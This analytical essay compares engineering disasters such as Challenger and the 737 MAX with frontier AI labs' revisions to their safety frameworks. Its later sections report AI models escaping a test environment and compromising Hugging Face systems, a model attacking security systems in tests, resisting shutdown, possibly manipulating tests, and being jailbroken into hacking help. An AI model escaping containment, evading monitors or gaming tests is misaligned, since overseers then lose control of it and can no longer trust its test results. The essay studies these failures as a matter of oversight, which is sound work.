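Interviews like those Gates held can show how people explain leaving a danger to others, but not how they act as the warnings build up. Engineering disasters provide better evidence of this, because investigators can read the memos, question the people involved and work out who knew what, and when. In the best-documented case, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers and managers had known for years about the weakness that killed the crew.

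### Eight years of warnings about the O-rings

Two solid-fuel rockets helped lift the shuttle. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each rocket in segments, and two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inches thick, sealed every joint between segments. The secondary ring was supposed to stop any hot gas that got past the primary ring. In a 1977 test, engineers found that pressure bent the joint open instead of closing it, which could leave the secondary ring loose.

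Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray was an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. He called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". In January 1978 he drafted a memo for his branch chief to sign, which warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". A second memo followed a year later. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either memo.

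The shuttle first flew in April 1981, and the damage began on its second flight.

| Date | What engineers found | What the programme did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the next flight's readiness review |
| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the secondary ring might not work as a backup | Listed the joint as a single point of failure, then waived the rule that required a backup |
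| February 1984 | Two primary rings had eroded on one flight | Calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and accepted it, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Soot had got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring from an April flight had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and its backup had eroded too | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight |

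From 1984 the programme had a calculation to justify each decision to fly, but the first showed a safety margin of only about 5%. The ring found in June 1985 had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. It came from a different kind of joint, at the rocket's nozzle, and engineers decided that it had not been sealing and that an inadequate leak check had missed this. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that such a wrong prediction about one joint should have made him doubt the prediction about the other. He replied that a leak check at higher pressure would now catch the fault.

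That check was also causing damage. Technicians pumped in air to test the seal, and the air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. When they doubled the pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56%. When they doubled it again, the share reached 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew about the side effect but kept the higher pressure because it tested the seal better.

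Some engineers never got used to the damage. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned a vice-president in writing that the joint could fail and cost lives. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that the team assigned to fix the seals was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it solved the problem, but he later told a commissioner that he had not said this "to the right people".

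In December Thiokol asked NASA to mark the O-ring problem as closed, although engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who wrote the first request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to do it".

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted temperatures well below freezing for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Cold rubber springs back slowly, which gave them a good reason to wait. In Thiokol's tests the year before, a squeezed ring stayed in contact with the moving metal at 100°F and lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

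Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful launches without it. He added that the rule might delay the launch until April. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to.

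Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again, but gave up when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers reversed the recommendation.

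Lund later told the presidential commission that NASA had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could prove that the seal would fail, because damaged seals had held before. This reversal may have led to the launch, since the side that has to prove its case usually loses when the evidence is uncertain.

The evidence was also stronger than anyone at the teleconference realised. The participants compared the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern, but they left out the undamaged flights. With those flights included, rings in the joints between segments had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is only about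 1 in 300.

The joint was at about 31°F (−1°C) when *Challenger* took off. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that nobody had told them about Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

### Calculation or mistake?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan chose to study NASA because the *Challenger* disaster looked like typical misconduct, but she found "something completely different" in the archives, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She had started from the obvious explanation, that managers knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to the schedule. Sociologists call such a person an "amoral calculator", someone who breaks a rule or causes harm when they expect to gain more than they lose.

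Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, summarises her conclusions from an archive of more than 200,000 documents. She calls the Challenger launch a mistake and explains it by the normalization of deviance, the process by which a breach of a safety norm comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Engineers and managers first treated each damaged O-ring as an increased risk. They then analysed the damage, fixed what looked like a local cause, and reclassified the remaining risk as acceptable. When a later flight came back undamaged, this seemed to confirm the analysis. They also expected faults in a new kind of spacecraft, and following every procedure made them more confident.

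Vaughan accepts that NASA was under pressure. It had won Congress's support for the shuttle by promising frequent flights and income from carrying satellites, so a long halt for tests would have been costly. But she thinks this pressure shaped what seemed reasonable to people before they consciously weighed anything. By her account, on the night before the launch, all but one of Thiokol's engineers expected more damage to the rings but not a catastrophe.

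The presidential commission was harsher, concluding that Thiokol's managers had changed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Marshall had not reported the launch constraint to the next level of management, though NASA required it to, which contradicts Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules. Vaughan thinks the commission misunderstood NASA's procedures and the language its managers used.

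Her account is more convincing for the years before 1986. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol stood to gain from losing a shuttle, and engineers as well as managers kept recommending that it fly. Her account explains the night before the launch less well. Thiokol's managers, who dealt with NASA as a customer, changed their minds that night, while its most outspoken engineers did not. Mason denied that NASA's comments had much effect on him, but managers can give in to a customer without believing that they are risking lives to keep a contract.

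Other kinds of wrongdoing may also rarely involve calculation. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed signs that anyone had carefully weighed the advantages and disadvantages. People can know that something is forbidden and still see it as normal. In one price-fixing case, executives at makers of heavy electrical equipment knew they were breaking the law, but they were following industry customs and did not think of themselves as deviant.

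Normalization makes it harder to judge neglect by comparing people's conduct with their own estimate of a risk. As people get used to warning signs, their estimates fall, so they can pass this test while the danger stays the same or grows. Mulloy passes because he acted consistently with his belief that the joint was safe enough. Ebeling comes closer to failing, because he thought deliveries should stop but did not tell anyone who could stop them. Yet he did far more about the danger than Mulloy did, and he called the engineers together when he heard the forecast.

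### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues examine four mechanisms in the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

Boeing is the clearest example of production pressure. When its rival Airbus announced a new version of the A320, Boeing chose to modify the 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more. If regulators accepted the modified plane as a 737 variant, airlines could also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots. The new model's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, but Boeing later gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Its staff judged each change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings set off the software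 on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not override it, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

False assurance from past success is the belief that something must be safe because it has not failed yet. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the *Challenger* commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Barkett and colleagues call the inference logically invalid, which goes slightly too far, because 24 safe flights are weak evidence of safety. If every launch had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. Damage that exceeds the predicted maximum is evidence of danger, even if the flight lands safely. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, note that industries that measure safety by the absence of incidents are sometimes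 surprised by large fatal accidents.

NASA also had a problem with structural secrecy, in which a warning gets lost between departments. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on summaries. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis of the O-rings reached the top review as a single chart, with no mention of temperature.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling and part of the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the same kind of valve 18 months earlier, but their reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors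 urged his colleagues to send operators clear instructions, but the company still had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later.

Barkett and colleagues put more weight on the operators' habit of handling small faults informally. Each workaround saved time but meant that nobody analysed the fault or told others about it.

The last mechanism is weakened independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that was supposed to check it. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. NASA had its own safety staff,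 but nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and no witness mentioned the safety staff during many hours of testimony to the presidential commission.

Deliberate wrongdoing can also occur alongside these mechanisms. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. That looks more like calculation than gradual drift, although Barkett and colleagues find all the conditions for drift at Boeing too.

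### How well does the theory hold up?

Normalization of deviance has become a popular explanation for accidents. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) covers 33 papers that applied the idea to safety in high-risk industries, selected from 147 found in four databases. Fourteen dealt with healthcare, and the others covered fields such as oil and gas, railways, aviation and firefighting. Production pressure, workplace culture and a lack of bad consequences came up in all the main sectors. Some papers described how new safety equipment can encourage people to take more risks, because they treat it as a solution rather than a last line of defence.

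The review by Sedlar and colleagues shows that people in many industries recognise normalization of deviance, but not how often it leads to disaster. The team searched for papers that used that phrase or a close equivalent, so they mostly found authors who already thought the idea was useful. Thirteen of the 33 papers were conceptual articles, and the team did not use a formal tool to assess the quality of any of them. Barkett and colleagues therefore overstate the review when they cite it as consistent evidence that the same dynamics occur in every sector.

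The three famous cases can't show how much a pressure such as a tight schedule adds to the risk of disaster, because researchers chose projects that had already failed. Suppose investigators find heavy schedule pressure in nine out of ten disasters in an industry. If nine out of ten of its safe projects were under the same pressure, we would learn nothing from the finding about what caused the disasters. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. To measure the added risk, researchers would have to follow many similar organisations, including those that never have an accident.

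Hindsight makes the warning that came true stand out from the others. Vaughan argues that before the Challenger accident the signs looked weak, mixed or routine to the people who had to interpret them, and one senior NASA official remembered the boosters as among the programme's least worrying parts. To judge that official fairly, we would need to know how many equally alarming memos about other parts came to nothing. But Boisjoly's letter named the joint that later failed, and he wrote it six months before the accident, so hindsight can't explain it away.

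The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is better evidence for Vaughan's theory because she had published it seven years earlier. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank on at least 30 missions, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. Then a piece punctured the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Sedlar and colleagues cite a study in which reports of anomalies declined before each of the two shuttle disasters. The researchers thought crews and engineers had stopped reporting familiar faults, though repairs could explain some of the decline. The official *Columbia* report also blamed NASA's organisation, but it is not independent support for Vaughan because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote the relevant chapter.

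### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow used Three Mile Island to argue that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however good the managers. In these systems, the parts interact in ways that nobody can foresee, and one failure triggers the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may make things worse because they add more parts that can interact. Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

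A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, looked instead for organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the operators of a nuclear plant. These organisations treated small faults as possible signs of larger ones and rewarded people for reporting them. A sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the airborne planes to land elsewhere and searched until they found the tool. The next day, the sailor's superiors formally commended him.

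On carriers, authority also shifted to whoever had the relevant knowledge. The chain of command is strict, but when planes were landing, even a junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop the operation without asking an officer. Several people watched each landing from different positions, so that one could catch what another missed. At Thiokol, Boisjoly had examined the damaged joints himself, but he could only advise, and his managers made the final decision without him.

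This research has the opposite selection problem, because the Berkeley group chose organisations that had succeeded. Aircraft carriers also have advantages that many organisations lack. Their crews repeat the same operations thousands of times and can learn from accidents that don't destroy the ship, and a navy can pause flights for an afternoon without losing customers.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal. It had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but he found a long series of close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because a test tape simulating such an attack was running just as a satellite appeared over the horizon. Sagan also found that officials had reasons to play down such incidents, which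 made it harder to learn from them. He concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Berkeley group showed that good practice can make accidents much rarer, and Perrow denied only that it can eliminate them. Whether making accidents rarer is enough depends on how bad an accident would be. If the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of at least one disaster over 50 years is about 5%. An airline might accept that risk of losing one aircraft, but hardly anyone would accept it for a nuclear war.

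### Asilomar: researchers who stopped first

In the early 1970s a group of biologists put off some of their own experiments before anyone had been hurt. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to insert DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the work after another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him in 1971 to object that the bacteria might escape and spread.

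In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly easy way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. This technique, called recombinant DNA, made such experiments possible for many laboratories. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. The signatories expected the technique to be extremely useful, and several worked with it. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause.

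About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that most work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and researchers would still avoid the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made these ideas formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared harm failed to appear.

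Several conditions made the pause easier than it would be in most industries. The field was small, and most of the people in it worked at universities on public grants, so a few leading scientists could reach nearly everyone and funders could enforce the rules. The letter named particular experiments, which left researchers plenty of other work, and the planned meeting gave them a way to resume. They also had selfish reasons for caution. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be sued if someone was harmed, and many scientists feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if the field did not act first.

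Above all, hardly anyone yet had money at stake. That was already changing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In 2008 Berg wrote that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked for public institutions, and that this had changed because many now worked for companies. Companies that train AI models today have money at stake, so their position is closer to Boeing's than to Berg's.

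Some critics thought the biologists had overreacted. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at Asilomar for ending the pause. The absence of harm since then does not settle whether he was right, because nobody knows what would have happened without the precautions.

Other critics thought the meeting had been too narrow. Scientists chose the participants, who were nearly all scientists themselves, apart from a few lawyers and some journalists. Laboratory staff and people who lived near the laboratories had no representatives. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the riskier work at Harvard and MIT until a board of local citizens had reviewed it. Historians and sociologists have since argued that treating the danger as a technical problem of containment let scientists keep the decisions to themselves.

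The organisers also deliberately left out the ethics of altering human genes and the use of the technique in biological weapons. Leaving out weapons looks worse in retrospect, because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme that went on to use genetic engineering to develop them.

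## Do today's laboratories show the same patterns?

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms from the disaster cases now operate at the frontier AI laboratories. They think the laboratories are in some ways in a worse position than NASA or Boeing, because they are young companies facing all these pressures at once, and nobody can measure a flaw in an AI model the way an engineer measures damage to an O-ring. But they have no proof that standards are slipping. They concede that safety researchers' resignations and companies' repeated changes to their safety rules would also occur if the laboratories were learning under difficult conditions.

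### Telling learning from drift

Each leading laboratory publishes a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Barkett and colleagues propose using revisions to these frameworks to test whether a company is learning or deviance is becoming normal. If the company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety findings and make the thresholds stricter or more precise. If deviance is becoming normal, the revisions should follow moves by rivals, and the wording should become more permissive and leave more room to respond to competitors. The researchers left carrying out the test for future work.

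Dates alone can't settle much, because so much happens in AI. Suppose that rivals make an important move about once a month on average, at random times, and that important safety findings appear equally often. The chance that at least one rival's move falls in the 30 days before any given revision is

1 − e^(−1) = 0.63

or 63%, and the chance for a safety finding is the same. About 40% of revisions would then follow both within a month, even if neither had influenced them.

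A rival's move can also raise standards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. And a company may loosen a rule because it found that the rule did no good. The content of a change and the reason given for it therefore matter as much as its timing.

### What the laboratories changed

The table covers the main revisions at three companies. Anthropic's revisions are in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's document is the *Frontier Safety Framework*.

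| Date | Company | What changed | Stated reason | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | An early sign that a model could copy itself and survive on its own now led to more tests, not automatic safeguards. A new threshold covered AI that speeds up AI research. | The old threshold did not justify the safeguards | OpenAI had released its first reasoning model a month earlier |
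| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels for dangerous models, with a statement that following the rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Lessons from experts and from using the first version | The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap, strong rival model |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed weaker safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Persuasion left the list of tracked risks. | More capable models, faster releases and more experience | Press reports described shorter safety testing |
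| May 2025 | Anthropic | Its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Such thefts added little to the dangers at that level | Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation, and models that might resist human control | Lessons from using earlier versions | Researchers had shown models resisting shutdown in tests |
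| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped the promise to pause if safeguards fell behind. Added regular risk reports. | Unclear tests, slow governments and limits on what one company can do | OpenAI had released a model with "High" cyber risk that month |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI | Began a rewrite, with stricter isolation and monitoring of models in training | Models were reaching levels that had been theoretical | OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment, and a new one was near the "Critical" level |

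OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion within five months, so neither was simply following the other. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through other policies, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, while Google DeepMind made manipulation a reason for extra safeguards.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is the strongest evidence of drift. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation,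 and that no company could meet some of the higher requirements alone. In a press statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" as a reason.

In the policy, Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be right, and it is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model implies about a team that takes precautions while its rivals don't. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because it expected to face that choice in the future.

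Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy retains two promises to delay, both dependent on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

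OpenAI's clause about rivals has more conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, the company must confirm that the other developer's system is dangerous and lacks comparable protection, judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The clause limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but if the rival is careless, that limit could be very low.

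Other revisions are harder to classify. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model did not need stricter safeguards merely for reaching the level of self-copying ability that the company had first set as the threshold. This could be like a scientist correcting a bad first guess, or like NASA reclassifying O-ring damage. The timing of the May 2025 change is more awkward, because the company narrowed a security standard just before it first had to comply.

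Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026. One way for a model to cross it is to double the pace of AI progress. In July the company clarified that the overall pace must double. If progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI, and AI brings it back to that speed, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration and that the threshold has been hard to define. That is a fair reason, but the threshold also determines when outside review becomes compulsory and when the promises about competitors apply, so a narrower definition delays those duties.

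The record is mixed by Barkett and colleagues' test. OpenAI's April 2025 clause and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite each loosened a commitment, mainly in response to competition. Google DeepMind's September 2025 additions and OpenAI's August 2026 changes made the rules stricter after new evidence of danger.

### Production pressure

It is easier to check whether a company has kept a promise of resources than a promise of caution. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured up to then. Because the promise was tied to the 2023 amount, it would come to only 2% of the total once the company had ten times as much computing power. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*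 that the team never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team the same month. This fits production pressure well, because managers could leave the team short of computing power by judging each time that a product needed the chips more, without ever deciding that alignment was unimportant.

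A race also reduces the time available for testing. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's April 2025 framework appeared shortly after reports that the company had made its safety reviews much shorter than they had been for GPT-4. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, since automated tests can do in hours what took people weeks. The framework cites frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with slower expert studies to check them. But this means that the release schedule determined the kind of testing, when safety would require the schedule to depend on the testing.

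OpenAI has since accepted some large expenses and delays for safety. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. It also says that securing the company's research systems had caused "great cost and delays". Both claims are the company's own, and monitoring is not the alignment research it promised in 2023. But OpenAI would not have chosen an expense of that size if it saw safety only as an obstacle.

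Competition has also spread some precautions. Anthropic says it hoped its first safety policy would start a "race to the top", and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. But competition can also weaken precautions, because a company that drops a promise makes it easier for the others to do without it.

### False assurance from past success

Barkett and colleagues worry that each model a company releases without disaster lowers the standard of proof for the next one. Such a decline is hard to find in the companies' safety frameworks, which require evidence for each new model. Since October 2024 Anthropic's policy has required a positive case that a model is far enough from a danger threshold, so a lack of evidence of danger, or earlier releases without disaster, would not be enough.

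Anthropic's handling of biological risk is good evidence against the mechanism. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a longer laboratory trial gave unclear results. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, whereas NASA launched *Challenger* on similarly unclear evidence.

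OpenAI's record on cybersecurity is worse. Its framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for large-scale internal use of a model with "High" cyber ability. In February 2026, outside experts said that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that they apply only when a model can also operate on its own for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability.

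The framework gives some support to both sides. Its description of the risk includes the phrase about autonomy, but its list of required safeguards doesn't make autonomy a condition, so the critics' reading is the plainer one. OpenAI also relied on the lack of a demonstration of such autonomy, but in July other OpenAI models reportedly acted on their own for days during a test, broke out of the environment meant to contain them and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

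OpenAI had been monitoring the kinds of training and internal use it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model could use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. This looks more like a misjudged priority than years of accepted damage. To call it normalization, we would need to know whether smaller escapes had happened before and how staff had recorded them.

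The company responded to the incident differently from how NASA responded to damaged rings. It used the incident to build a new test, which gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an existing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took that chance in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while the next model, Astra, never did.

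A score of zero is reassuring only if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and the problem applies equally to OpenAI's tests. Testers could also sometimes trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking. It refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for the older model, and OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the rest.

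### Structural secrecy

Until 2024 OpenAI kept information from outsiders by asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. The company then released former employees from the promise.

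This goes beyond structural secrecy as Vaughan described it, because somebody wrote the agreement to keep people quiet. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, though it did not tie them to shares, and began removing them in 2024. Its policy now bars it from using such agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.

Once people were free to speak, some described conditions that outsiders could not have seen. William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have got around the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models. He also said that OpenAI put speed ahead of rigour. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing such accounts and placing them on one timeline with rule changes and product launches, so that agreement between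 independent witnesses would count as evidence.

Senior safety staff continued to leave OpenAI in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year; Joshua Achiam, who had led a team called mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The article does not give their reasons. People leave for better jobs, for family or because they are tired, and resignations don't show how many other staff are satisfied with the company's safety work. Departures are therefore weak evidence about standards, unless the person explains what went wrong and others confirm it. They can still do harm, because a safety team loses what its departing leaders remember about past warnings.

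Reorganisation can have the same effect. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's summary of press reports, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The company had already broken up Leike's team in May 2024 and its AGI readiness team that October. Spreading out safety work might bring it closer to the people who train the models, but it might also leave nobody responsible for combining what each group finds, as in the earlier example of the three teams.

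Anthropic has narrowed the group of employees who must receive its full reports on the risks of its models, which its policy requires every three to six months. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance received them. Now the company has to share them with only 200 people, about 4% of its workforce in November, and the others get a version with as little removed as possible. Anthropic says that some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Leaks of such details could help an attacker, but the company had also presented its many informed employees as a check on what it tells the public, and that check is weaker with fewer of them.

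Both companies have built channels that NASA lacked. Anthropic's staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously to someone outside the responsible officer's line of command, and the board gets an update every quarter. At OpenAI, when the new monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on whoever wants to continue, whereas before the *Challenger* launch it fell on those who wanted to stop.

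### Independent oversight

Barkett and colleagues say that the erosion of independent oversight is perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms at AI laboratories. "Erosion" doesn't fit well, though, because there was little oversight to begin with. The laboratories wrote the first rules themselves and decided whether they had followed them, whereas Boeing weakened a regulator that had existed for decades.

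Company leaders still make the main decisions. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews dangerous models, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints its members and can decide without it. OpenAI's framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy judge whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that rivals pose the same risk anyway.

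Anthropic's rules on outside review are stricter about who may do it than about when it must happen. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and can publish criticism. But the company has to arrange a review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report also leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust can also demand a review.

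Outside pressure has nevertheless grown since 2024. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the government asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer. But the federal review process is voluntary, and the government has not published its details.

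OpenAI has gone further than the law requires in one respect. In November it let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for handling conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This is closer to real inspection than anything Barkett and colleagues found, but OpenAI designed the arrangement and can end it. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, asked Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory safety rules, which OpenAI could not end.

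The best-known outside ranking is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the 2025 editions, researchers collected evidence on more than 30 indicators from public documents and a company questionnaire. Independent experts then graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and existential safety, and the institute averaged the grades. In summer 2025, no company got more than a D for existential safety.

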